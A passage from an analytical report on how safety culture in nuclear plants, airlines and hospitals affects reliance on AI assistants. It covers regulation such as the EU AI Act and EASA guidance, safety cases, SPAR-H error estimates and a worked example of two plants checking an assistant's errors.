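That explanation is uncertain because the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

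The detection rate in examinations with AI was also lower than the rate before the AI was introduced, although one would expect the AI's help to raise it. The difference could be due to chance, a change in the patients or workload, or doctors becoming less attentive in general.

Lower attention would be harmful, but it is a different problem from lost skill. A doctor who relies on the AI to spot growths might search less carefully without it, yet still be able to find them if she tried. Extra training would do little for her, but reminding her that the AI is off might help a lot. Researchers cannot tell from detection rates alone whether doctors have lost skill or are paying less attention.

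A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test all of them without it on the same recorded examinations. Until someone runs one, the Polish result is a reason to monitor skills but not proof that AI destroys them. It is also limited evidence about assistants that write text, since spotting a growth on video takes different skills from judging whether a report about a valve is relevant.

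The Army's Patriot crews also lost skills through lack of practice. An organisation can guard against this by having staff do some work unaided and recording how well they do. Once a month, for example, a plant engineer might diagnose a fault before opening the assistant. If her results get worse, the record will show this before the assistant fails.

### Whether an assistant can strengthen a culture

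An assistant could also strengthen safety culture. HROs try to learn from small failures, and NIVA's Operating Experience Assistant could make this easier. Kirwan suggests that an assistant could make sure a crew hears every member's view before deciding, which would flatten the authority gradient.

The best example so far comes from HAIKU's work with an airport that wanted to understand its recurring incidents. The researchers had hoped machine learning would find the causes, but there were too few incidents and the records varied too much. When they showed the data to the airport's staff at a meeting, the group soon spotted a pattern. Staff can now explore the data through interactive dashboards. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, this "seems to enhance" safety culture because staff can investigate incidents they would otherwise come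 to accept as normal.

That judgement is an impression, unsupported by survey scores or incident rates from before and after. The airport's experience is also better evidence for showing people their own data than for using AI, since the algorithm had failed to find the pattern. The three specialists expected an assistant to have little effect on whether staff read reports of past incidents, and noted that simpler tools can store the reports.

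Prompts have a mixed record too. Alerts in Copenhagen did not clearly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests, and hospital staff learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. Staff prompted to check a valve's model number may do so for a month and then start clicking past the prompt without checking. There is therefore less evidence that assistants strengthen safety culture than that they weaken it, and much of the evidence that they weaken it is indirect.

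A plant could run its own test by having the assistant ask engineers to name at least one possible cause before it displays an answer. After six months, the plant would switch the prompt off for a few weeks and see whether the engineers still named a cause first. If they did, the assistant would have helped build a habit that could outlast it. If they stopped, the prompt might still be worth keeping, but the plant should not count on the engineers to think of possible causes without it.

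## What current rules and standards ask about culture

Current AI rules mostly cover how a supplier designs an AI system and how the organisation using it trains and supervises its staff. They do not require a plant, for example, to test regularly whether its engineers think of causes before reading an assistant's answer. Nuclear and aviation regulators have separate, much older rules on safety culture. These already bind many HROs, but they were not written with AI assistants in mind.

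We can compare the rules by asking whether they mention culture or only training and oversight, what evidence the deploying organisation must produce, who checks that evidence, and whether anyone checks again once the assistant has been in use for a while.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024, and organisations that break it can face fines. It does not require a good safety culture. Its closest provisions are Article 4 on AI literacy, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the duties of deploying organisations.

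Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The measures must still suit what staff already know and where they will use the AI.

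Lawmakers wanted to make the rule less burdensome, particularly for smaller companies. The weaker duty also covers nuclear operators, although that reason hardly applies to an operator with its own training department and simulators. A hospital could probably satisfy Article 4 with a short course on its software, and the attendance records would not show whether nurses can recognise a wrong alert.

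Articles 14 and 26 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. However, Mosier and colleagues' experiment with pilots suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

Under Article 26, the deploying organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected employees before introducing the system at work. The requirement for authority matters most for speaking up. Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse, could not override a sepsis alert without a physician's approval. A European hospital with the same policy might comply by naming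 the physician as overseer, which would leave its nurses no freer to object.

The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but left their wording unchanged. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as software that prioritises emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

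The Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital therefore does not come under Article 26 just because its nurses gradually stop checking a system whose design stays the same.

Other assistants may not count as high-risk. For many systems, this depends on whether they are a "safety component". The European Union's amended definition of that term excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or efficiency, but still includes any AI whose failure would endanger people. If a European nuclear plant bought a document assistant similar to NIVA, the supplier could call it user assistance. A regulator could reply that a missed report about valve failures is dangerous if engineers rely on the assistant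 to find such reports. Whether the assistant is a safety component therefore depends partly on how well the engineers check its results, and the amended definition includes no method for establishing that.

National authorities will supervise most deploying organisations. Suppliers must monitor their systems after sale, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on their monitoring plans. Neither arrangement requires anyone to check whether operators still catch the system's errors a year later.

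### Aviation's AI rules

The AI Act affects civil aviation indirectly. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. But this obligation covers only Section 2 of the relevant chapter, and the duties of deploying organisations are in Section 3. An airline's duties as the user of an assistant will therefore depend on aviation's own rules.

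EASA is still writing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to extend to more areas of aviation later. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each area. EASA's list of recent work, from September 2026, includes only the first proposal.

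EASA also publishes guidance, which it calls a concept paper. It released a draft of the third issue in June and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist or work with people. Its human factors objectives apply to the "applicant", the company seeking approval. For example, the applicant should design a collaborative system that can propose alternatives and defend its position. If the system speaks, it should detect when a pilot has misunderstood it and stay silent when others need to talk. It should also tell users about its limits, because people may expect too much of a machine that converses like a human.

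These objectives could shift control over working habits from the airline to the supplier. Today, an airline's policy determines how a pilot and co-pilot divide their tasks, and crew resource management puts that policy into practice. When an AI collaborates with the crew, EASA expects its developers to define roles and tasks. An airline that has spent years teaching its crews to cross-check one way could find that the assistant is designed for a different division of work. However, EASA also suggests that operators should be able to adapt the system to their needs.

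In September, EASA (2026) summarised its approach for aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. The summary does not mention culture, but some of the questions it recommends would lead an inspector to it, such as whether the role expected of the human is realistic in abnormal operations, and how an organisation will detect misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA also warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

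EASA's approach to AI tools depends even more on what people do. The agency suggests that a tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose) if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on the outputs without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

Exempting tools from qualification when their output is independently verified directs effort to the tools that most need it, but only if someone does the verification. If a maintenance company's manual requires independent verification but its engineers just read the output and sign, the tool is used with neither qualification nor independent verification.

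### Nuclear regulators on AI

In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It discusses human and organisational factors as well as software engineering, and advises more care where a system has more autonomy or its failure would do more harm. Its principles impose no new duties, so each regulator still relies on its own licensing and inspection rules.

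The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is rewriting its AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said that when a licensee uses AI, the NRC needs to understand "what it does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail". These are sensible questions about the system, but to judge a deployment, the NRC would also have to ask who at the plant would notice a failure and whether that person could stop the work.

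Carusone described something closer to a checking norm when she spoke about the NRC's own staff. She wants them to know when AI is appropriate, how to validate its output, how to challenge it and when human judgement must prevail. The NRC uses Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool called SimplifAI. It hopes AI will let inspectors spend less time on paperwork and help reviewers find information faster. If the NRC counts only the time saved, it may encourage staff to skip checks.

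### Voluntary frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, calls on organisations to commit to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. It also calls for policies that encourage critical thinking and put safety first when people design, deploy and use AI. An accompanying Playbook suggests measures such as protecting whistleblowers and giving people a way to challenge decisions about AI.

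The NIST framework is voluntary, and no regulator inspects organisations against it. An airline can write a policy on critical thinking and say it follows the framework, even if its first officers never question the assistant. A customer or regulator could make parts of the framework binding by writing them into a contract or rule.

Generic guidance is also hard to apply. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, build on an earlier project that condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into 258. They found that many of these documents set goals without explaining how to reach them, and gave the same advice to very different organisations. They think NIST's Playbook starts to connect goals to practice but covers only part of what organisations need. Their guide is not specific to any sector either, so a nuclear plant would still have to work out what "critical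 thinking" means for a control-room crew with two minutes to decide.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published recommendations for US hospitals on the responsible use of AI. These include oversight by hospital leaders, staff training, monitoring of the AI where it is used, and confidential reporting of safety events that involve it.

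Of the recommendations, confidential reporting depends most on culture, because a hospital can set up a reporting channel that nurses are afraid to use. The recommendations are also voluntary. However, the Joint Commission's accreditation standards had long required hospital leaders to maintain a culture of safety and evaluate it regularly, so an accredited hospital could add questions about its AI assistant to the evaluations it already does.

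### Safety culture duties that already apply

Nuclear regulators have written the most detailed expectations about culture. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reproduces ten traits of a good safety culture from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which based them on an NRC policy statement of 2011. None of them mentions AI, but several apply easily to an assistant:

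| IAEA trait | What it could mean for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Questioning attitude | Engineers treat an odd answer as a possible sign of a larger fault |
| Raising concerns | A technician can object to the assistant's advice without fear of retaliation |
| Problem identification and resolution | Somebody investigates reported errors and corrects them promptly |
| Decision making | Everyone knows who is responsible for acting on the advice |
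| Work planning | The schedule includes time to check |
| Work environment | Managers tell staff what they did about a concern |

The duties vary in legal force. The NRC's policy statement describes what the agency expects of licensees but is not a regulation. Under the IAEA's safety requirements, senior managers must commission regular assessments of safety culture, but the requirements bind a plant only if its country adopts them. Canada's regulator requires nuclear power plants to assess their safety culture at least every five years.

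Aviation rules focus on reporting and safety management. A 2014 EU regulation requires airlines and other aviation organisations to collect incident reports and, after consulting staff representatives, to adopt written rules on how they will guarantee a just culture. A pilot who follows a wrong recommendation from an assistant and reports it should already have some protection from punishment by her employer, although the regulation does not require the employer to record what the assistant displayed.

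The next table compares these duties with the newer AI rules.

| Rule or framework | Does it name culture? | Evidence from the deploying organisation | Who checks? | Is it checked again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, only literacy and oversight | For high-risk systems, competent overseers, monitoring and logs | Mostly national authorities | The organisation must monitor the system, but not its staff's habits |
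| EASA's AI guidance | Its 2026 summary covers training and human oversight | Intended use, human role, test results and plans for monitoring | Aviation authorities | Yes, including for misuse and incidents |
| Nuclear regulators' 2024 paper | It covers human and organisational factors | No new requirement | Each regulator, under existing rules | Depends on existing rules |
| NIST framework | Yes | None is compulsory | Nobody outside, unless a contract or rule says so | The organisation decides |
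| US hospital guidance on AI | It concentrates on governance, training and reporting | None is compulsory | The hospital itself | It recommends monitoring |
| Existing nuclear duties | Yes | Assessments of safety culture, in some countries | The operator and its regulator | Yes, for example every five years in Canada |
| Existing aviation duties | Yes, as just culture in the EU | A reporting system and written just-culture rules | Aviation authorities | Through routine oversight |

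The AI Act allows for fines but does not mention culture. NIST does, but it cannot require anyone to show evidence of it. Only the older duties set an expectation about culture that a regulator can visit to check. However, an assessment every five years is infrequent for software that changes so often, and assessors may not think to ask about an AI assistant.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

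People who think the existing duties are enough can argue that a questioning attitude should apply to an assistant as much as to a pressure gauge. A separate AI rule could duplicate work or assign the same problem to two departments. Unlike rules about a particular technology, a duty to raise concerns also does not go out of date. Crichton and colleagues lend this view some support. They describe AI models as software at their core and advise organisations to adapt their existing safety and governance processes wherever possible.

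The European Union partly accepted this argument in 2026. Suppliers can integrate AI risks into their existing risk and quality management. The Commission can also limit some of the AI Act's requirements for certain products where another law gives equal or better protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Judging whether the protection is equal will be difficult if the other law does not cover how people use AI advice.

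Those who want separate requirements can reply that general duties miss problems specific to AI. For example, a plant could do well on all ten traits while its engineers rarely open the records an AI assistant cites. A good assessor would consider this a failure of the questioning attitude, but only if she knew the plant used an assistant and what checking it involves.

Existing duties also bind the plant or airline more than the software company. The National Academies raise a related concern about start-ups entering aviation, whose habits may help them develop products quickly but conflict with certification requirements. They suggest the FAA could make a newcomer share safety data before it tests its proposals, and let it expand only as its safety record justifies. The FAA could apply the same idea to suppliers of AI assistants, though the National Academies were not writing about them.

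Where a regulator already assesses safety culture, adding a few questions about the AI assistant would cost less than a separate regime and would leave the assessment to people who know the plant. The regulator could ask how often engineers check the assistant's answers, how they report its errors and what they do after an update. An organisation with no safety culture duty, such as a police force that uses face recognition, would need its own requirement or a condition in the rule that lets it use the system.

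### Whether a regulator can judge culture

Some people object to any such requirement because a regulator cannot judge culture objectively. The National Academies describe a theory by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein that explains the difficulty. Schein divided culture into visible things such as dress codes and rewards, the values an organisation says it holds, and the assumptions its members share. People take these assumptions so much for granted that they struggle to put them into words. For example, an inspector who reads a hospital's statement that nurses may override the assistant will not learn from it that the nurses believe only troublemakers do so.

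In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for giving inspectors no guidance on how to evaluate an airline's safety culture. An international group of aviation regulators recommends assessing it through surveys, workshops and interviews. FAA staff concluded that such assessments would take too many resources for routine oversight and need specialist skills. The National Academies agree that a regulator could not be expected to evaluate an operator's culture through inspections alone.

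The FAA instead changed its inspectors' existing forms to prompt them to record worrying behaviour related to safety culture. Researchers at the agency also recommended training inspectors in the subject. The National Academies think this may be enough to catch surface signs of a weak culture. The NRC had taken a similar step in 2006, when it began linking inspection findings at plants to aspects of safety culture.

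Some behaviour around an AI assistant is easier to inspect than most because software can record it. Suppose a plant says its engineers open the cited reports for 90 percent of answers. An inspector picks 20 answers at random from the log and raises a concern if the engineers opened the reports for fewer than 15 of them. If the plant's claim is true, she will mistakenly raise a concern about 1 percent of the time. If the true share is 60 percent, she will raise one about 87 percent of the time. Any inspector who applied the rule to the same 20 answers would reach the same result.

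That result shows how the engineers behave, but the cause is still a matter of judgement. They may be complacent, they may have no time, or they may know from experience that certain reports never help. She would have to talk to some of them before deciding what the plant should change.

Penalties make this harder. A fine for a low count gives managers a reason to make engineers click on every report, and engineers a reason to say nothing about the schedule. A regulator could instead use a low count to start an inquiry and penalise only managers who learn of a problem and ignore it. That would be consistent with just culture, but it relies on the regulator to follow up.

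A regulator's own culture can also fail. The National Academies list weaknesses in Japan's nuclear regulator before the 2011 Fukushima accident, including too little independence from industry, too few staff, insufficient technical competence and complacency about risk. They also doubt that a regulator that relies heavily on prescriptive rules can help operators develop beyond following rules.

Regulators have difficulty measuring even their own culture. When the FAA's aviation safety office surveyed its staff in 2023, 37 percent replied, compared with 70 percent or more in the NRC's periodic surveys. The results suggested that employees felt free to speak up, but that the office needed to share lessons better and explain its leaders' decisions. The low response rate makes the finding about speaking up uncertain.

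The National Academies consider annual culture surveys too frequent, because the culture of a large organisation changes slowly. They recommend using some of the years between surveys for focus groups and conversations with front-line staff. An organisation that has just introduced an AI assistant may need to assess its culture sooner, because staff can become less careful about checking the assistant's output within months.

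## Building safety culture into a deployment assessment

A regulator may look at a plant's culture only once every few years, so the plant itself has to judge whether its staff can safely rely on a new AI assistant. It can set out that judgement in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

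A safety case starts with a claim, such as "nobody will repair a safety valve from the wrong procedure". Evidence consists of measurements and observations, such as test results and logs, and an argument explains why it supports the claim. Authors usually split a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

Suppose an assistant finds the right procedure 98 percent of the time. That leaves 20 wrong answers in every 1,000, so the plant also has to claim that somebody will notice them before work starts. It might write that "the operator will catch errors", which is a prediction about people rather than a fact about the system. The prediction assumes that engineers open the procedure, that the schedule gives them time to read it, and that a technician can contradict an engineer who has not read it. Each assumption is a claim about the plant's culture and needs its own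 evidence.

Dobbe describes an accident in which a company relied on such a prediction. In May 2016 a Tesla driving on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel, but this instruction was not evidence that they would. US investigators found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

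Evidence from one setting may also fail to support a claim about another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways. A hospital that reuses another hospital's safety case can make a similar mistake.

### HAIKU's assurance method

The HAIKU project developed a provisional method for finding problems between people and an AI assistant before deployment. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) apply it to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which suggests the order in which aircraft should use an airport's single runway. For example, one aircraft may be due to take off between two landings. If the second arrival speeds up, ISA may calculate that the gap is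 too short and move the take-off after both landings.

A human factors specialist leads the review. The other members are the design's owner, at least one AI developer, and controllers or pilots who have tried the assistant in a simulator or mock-up. They work through 160 questions in nine areas, including trust, explanations and what happens when the AI fails. The team may decide that the design meets a requirement, that the requirement is irrelevant, or that it is too early to tell. Otherwise the design has to change.

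Next, the team draws a diagram of what the human and the AI each do, moment by moment, and asks what could go wrong at each step. For ISA, the team used a checklist called SHELL, which covers procedures, equipment, surroundings and people. They found that if the connection to the screen failed, the controller would keep seeing an old sequence, and that a controller starting a shift in the middle of a sequence change would have to understand the change at once. To address the second problem, they recommended adding a short briefing on ISA to the handover checklist.

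The handover finding relates most closely to safety culture. A briefing only helps if controllers give it properly when they are tired and want to go home, and the method does not measure whether they do. The team can ask users whether the assistant might affect their role or motivation, but a few users in a mock-up cannot represent every shift.

The answers also depend on how strict the team is. One question is whether the assistant makes it clear that a situation it raised has been resolved. The team answered yes because arrows on the screen mark a change of sequence, but added that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows, which a count of yes answers would not show.

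Each analysis takes one to five days plus preparation, so a hospital or plant could find the time for one. Kirwan and colleagues applied the method to two prototypes and report that designers and users welcomed the resulting changes. They do not compare it with another method, so how many problems it misses is unclear. HAIKU's planned outputs also include a "case-based approach" to safety, human factors and security, according to CORDIS.

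### What an operator needs in order to keep control

Analysts in system safety, a field the engineer Nancy Leveson helped develop, treat safety as a property of the people, software and organisation together. They start from a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. A technician working on a safety valve from the wrong procedure is a hazard, even if nothing goes wrong. They then write a constraint that prevents the hazard, such as "nobody starts work before confirming the procedure's revision and the valve's number".

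Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for finding ways that control over a hazard can fail. Someone may take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. An engineer responsible for checking an assistant's answer could approve a wrong procedure, skip the check, check it after the technician has started work, or stop reading after the first page.

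Dobbe lists four conditions that anyone controlling a process has to meet. The table applies them to the engineer and adds a way culture could keep each one from being met.

| Condition | What the engineer needs | How culture could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | She knows which errors she must prevent | Managers praise only the jobs that finish early |
| Action | She can reject the answer and stop the job | The last person to stop a job got a bad review |
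| Observability | She can see the procedure's revision and whether the search worked | Nobody tells the next shift that the search is faulty |
| Model | She understands the valve and the assistant's usual mistakes | Colleagues do not talk about the errors they find |

A plant could therefore give her a "reject" button and still not meet the action condition, and an assessor who looked only at the screen would miss the failure.

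Leveson also doubts that probabilities are always the best way to understand risk, and Dobbe agrees. They worry that a low probability can lead people to overlook the conditions it depends on. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations multiply low failure probabilities, some supplied by the manufacturer, and then ignore the result because it is tiny. However, a plant choosing between two safeguards still needs some idea of how often each fails. It can use system safety to work out what must go right, and then measure how often that happens.

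### How nuclear risk analysis counts culture

Nuclear risk analysts already include culture in their calculations. SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, estimates how likely a person is to make an error in a task. It starts from a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening) and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies the relevant probability by eight factors, such as the time available, stress and the quality of the procedures.

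The eighth factor is "work processes". The NRC's step-by-step guidance calls it a "catch-all" that includes safety culture, communication, supervision and the way staff resolve problems. The analyst rates it poor, nominal or good. A poor or good rating requires clear signs that the factor made performance worse or better, so good communication within a crew does not justify a good rating unless it clearly helped.

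*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) gives the multipliers from the NRC's 2005 report. Suppose a control-room crew has to recognise that a cooling pump is failing and start the spare. The calculation below assumes the other seven factors are nominal.

| Work processes | Error in diagnosis | Error in action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
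| Good | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.85% |
| Nominal | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 | 1.1% |
| Poor | 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 | 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 | 2.5% |

A crew with poor work processes is about three times as likely to fail as one with good ones. If the crew has barely enough time, which multiplies the probability of both kinds of error by ten, the probability of failure ranges from 8.5 percent with good work processes to about 25 percent with poor ones.

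These multipliers rest largely on expert judgement. The first version of the method, from 1995, had a similar factor for communication and teamwork, but nobody had measured its effect on human reliability. The developers reasoned that poor communication in a crew is like poor training or a lack of procedures, so they gave poor communication the same multiplier, 10. In 1999 they broadened the factor to include plant culture, took its values partly from two other methods and adjusted them by judgement.

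With the 1995 multiplier, the crew with poor work processes would fail 11 percent of the time, more than four times the later estimate of 2.5 percent. The crew is the same in both calculations, so a plant should not treat the later figure as a measurement.

Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and may not multiply as the method assumes. For example, a poor culture may be why a crew has no procedure, but SPAR-H multiplies the chance of error by 50 for the missing procedure and by far less for the culture.

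*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations. The NRC based a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, on a collection of human-error data that it intends to expand. Another NRC method assumes that control-room crews have trained together within predefined team structures and work processes. An AI assistant that changes who checks what could make that assumption false.

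SPAR-H is still useful for assessing an AI assistant, mainly because it requires the analyst to write down a judgement about culture and the reasons for it. A plant can then replace the borrowed multiplier with one based on its own results as it collects them.

### How one habit can defeat two checks

Safety cases often rely on more than one check. Suppose an engineer and a supervisor each miss 5 percent of an assistant's errors. If their failures are independent, they both miss 0.25 percent of the errors (0.05 × 0.05).

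Now suppose habits differ between shifts. On 80 percent of shifts people check carefully, and each check misses 2 percent of errors. On the other 20 percent people are rushed or used to trusting the assistant, and each check misses 17 percent. The average is still 5 percent:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%

But the two checks now fail together more often:

0.8 × (0.02 × 0.02) + 0.2 × (0.17 × 0.17) = 0.0061, or about 0.6%

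Joint failures are about 2.4 times as common as simple multiplication would predict, although each check's average performance is unchanged. About 95 percent of them happen on the shifts with bad habits. A third check of the same kind would also help less than expected. Three independent checks would all fail on about one error in 8,000, but with these shifts they all fail on about one in 1,000.

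In general, the chance that both checks fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance, which measures how much the rate differs between shifts. Here that is 0.25 percent plus 0.36 percent. A plant that measures each check separately and reports only averages will miss the variance.

The calculation also suggests that the plant would gain more by spending money on its bad shifts. Halving the failure rate on good shifts, from 2 to 1 percent, reduces joint failures only from 0.61 to 0.59 percent, while halving the rate on bad shifts reduces them to 0.18 percent.

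This example still assumes that the two people check separately within each shift. The NRC's guidance on SPAR-H warns that a second checker is probably not independent if she stands over the operator's shoulder, knows and trusts him, and does not use a form. It attributes this dependence to a shared mindset, which new information can break. An assistant can create such a shared mindset among everyone who reads its answer.

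### One assistant at two plants

In this invented example, two nuclear plants buy the same assistant, which finds the maintenance procedure for a job and displays its steps. In tests at both plants, 2 percent of its answers are wrong, usually because it picks an old revision or a procedure for similar equipment. For work on safety equipment, both plants will accept at most two uncaught errors per 1,000 answers. The assistant makes 20 errors per 1,000 answers, so staff have to catch at least 90 percent of them.

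Each plant's safety case relies on four norms. The assessors decide before testing what results would refute them.

| Norm | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer opens the official procedure before work starts | Logs, separated by shift | Engineers on any shift open it for fewer than 75% of answers |
| A second person finds the procedure without seeing the assistant's answer | Both people's results on the same planted errors | Both people miss more than 10% of the errors |
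| A technician may stop a job even if the supervisor objects | Exercises in which a supervisor insists on the wrong procedure | Fewer than 20 of 25 technicians stop the job |
| Staff report wrong answers | A comparison of the errors staff noticed with those they reported | Staff report fewer than half of the errors they noticed |

The testers insert 200 errors at each plant and stop any that could reach real equipment. They record what both people do with every error, even when the first person catches it. Otherwise they could not tell how often the second person would have missed an error that the first one caught.

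| Result | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure opened on the worst shift | 81% | 40% |
| Errors the first person missed | 40 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Errors the second person missed | 44 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| Errors both people missed | 10 of 200 | 46 of 200 |
| Technicians who stopped the job | 22 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Noticed errors that staff reported | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimated uncaught errors per 1,000 answers | 1.0 | 4.6 |

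Plant A meets the limit. Five percent of the planted errors got past both people, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 9 percent, assuming the 200 results are independent. Even at the top of that range, there would be fewer than two uncaught errors per 1,000 answers. The test seems to reflect ordinary work, since engineers opened the procedure for 88 percent of answers during the test and 86 percent in the month before.

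Plant B fails, but an assessor who looked at each check separately could have approved it. The first person missed 30 percent of the errors and the second missed 32 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 9.6 percent of the errors, leaving 1.9 uncaught errors per 1,000 answers, just inside the limit. In fact, 23 percent of the errors got past both people, leaving about 4.6 per 1,000.

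Most of the missed errors were on the night shift, when both people missed 40 of 80. During the day both missed 6 of 120, about the same share as at Plant A. In interviews, night-shift workers say the second person usually has another job to finish and copies the procedure number from the first person's form.

The plants therefore give the assistant different roles. Plant A lets engineers use it to find procedures for planned work, including work on safety equipment, as long as both people check. The plant does not let them use it when responding to an alarm, because nobody has tested whether staff still check when they have only minutes to respond.

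Plant B lets staff use the assistant for training and work planning. Before anyone touches equipment, an engineer has to find the procedure in the official library herself. She can then ask the assistant and investigate any difference between its answer and the procedure.

Plant B's managers might ask for the wider permission for the day shift. The day-shift result is encouraging, but with only 120 errors the interval reaches about 10.5 percent, slightly over the limit. They would need to test more day-shift answers, and the plant would still fail two of the other norms. If technicians are afraid to stop a job and staff do not report errors, the plant may not find out when its day shift gets worse.

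Habits can drift after launch, so Leveson recommends watching leading indicators, which change before an accident. Each month Plant A looks at how often each shift opens the official procedure, how long the second check takes, how many of the errors staff notice they also report, and what happened to anyone who stopped a job. It also plants 20 new errors.

If both people miss four or more of the 20, Plant A adopts Plant B's restrictions until it knows why. If Plant A's checks stay as good as they are now, this would happen by chance in about 1.6 percent of months, or roughly once every five years. If its checks became as poor as Plant B's, the rule would detect the decline within one month about 71 percent of the time and within two months about 91 percent of the time. Plant A also restricts any shift that opens the procedure for fewer than 75 percent of answers.

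Plant A suspends use altogether after certain events, including a wrong procedure that passes both checks and reaches safety equipment, a software update that nobody at the plant has tested, and a loss of the logs. It also suspends use if a manager punishes someone for stopping a job in good faith. Even if the software is working perfectly, other technicians will hear about the punishment, and the result of 22 out of 25 may no longer hold.

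Plant B can earn the wider permission. It might schedule time at night for the second check and use a form that hides the first person's answer. It would then repeat the whole test, because better checks would not show that people had become less afraid to speak up.

The thresholds in this example are judgements. Someone could reasonably ask for 23 technicians out of 25, or for a limit of one uncaught error per 1,000 answers. But because the assessors write the thresholds down before the test, they cannot easily choose ones that Plant B happens to pass.

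### Gaming the measures

If how much a plant may use an assistant depends on its test results, its managers have a reason to improve the results without improving the checks. They could put their best engineers on shift during the test, tell staff when it will happen, or press people to open procedures without reading them. Dobbe warns that behaviour may change in anticipation of an audit and that auditors may lack independence.

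Questionnaires are especially easy to game. Staff who like the assistant, or whose bonus depends on it, can agree that they always check its output. Assessors should therefore not combine all the evidence into a single culture score and use it to set the assistant's permitted scope. A survey can help explain the results, and people will probably answer it more honestly if nothing depends on their answers.

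Results from tests with planted errors are harder to fake, because the surest way to pass is to catch the errors. However, someone may leak the list of errors, and people may learn to recognise the kind that testers like to plant. An organisation can reduce both problems by having someone outside line management write new errors each time and choose the shifts at random.

Dobbe also describes Leveson's "participatory audit", which is not punitive and examines every level of the organisation. At Plant B, the auditors would examine the managers who gave the night shift too little time as well as the technicians who signed without looking. This would give the technicians less reason to cheat, but the managers would still want the wider permission, so they should not run the test.

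Some gaming of the measures will remain, so assessors should use several that are hard to fake at the same time, and should distrust sudden improvements. If Plant B's night shift went from missing half of the errors to missing almost none within a month, the assessors should find out what changed before widening its permission.

### Safety cases that become paperwork

An organisation can also produce a safety case that nobody uses. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006, an inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case, the document arguing that it was safe, had become a paperwork exercise.

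Kroll and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which risk management becomes an end in itself and no longer reduces risk. An author who has to deliver a safety case by Friday looks for evidence that supports it. She may cite the supplier's accuracy figure, the training attendance list and the policy that engineers must check every answer, all of which can be genuine without showing that anyone checks.

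A serious objection to adding culture to a safety case is that culture is easy to write about vaguely. A chapter headed "Safety culture" that lists the company's values would lengthen the document without making the plant safer. It could also do harm if managers took the chapter as proof that somebody had dealt with the subject.

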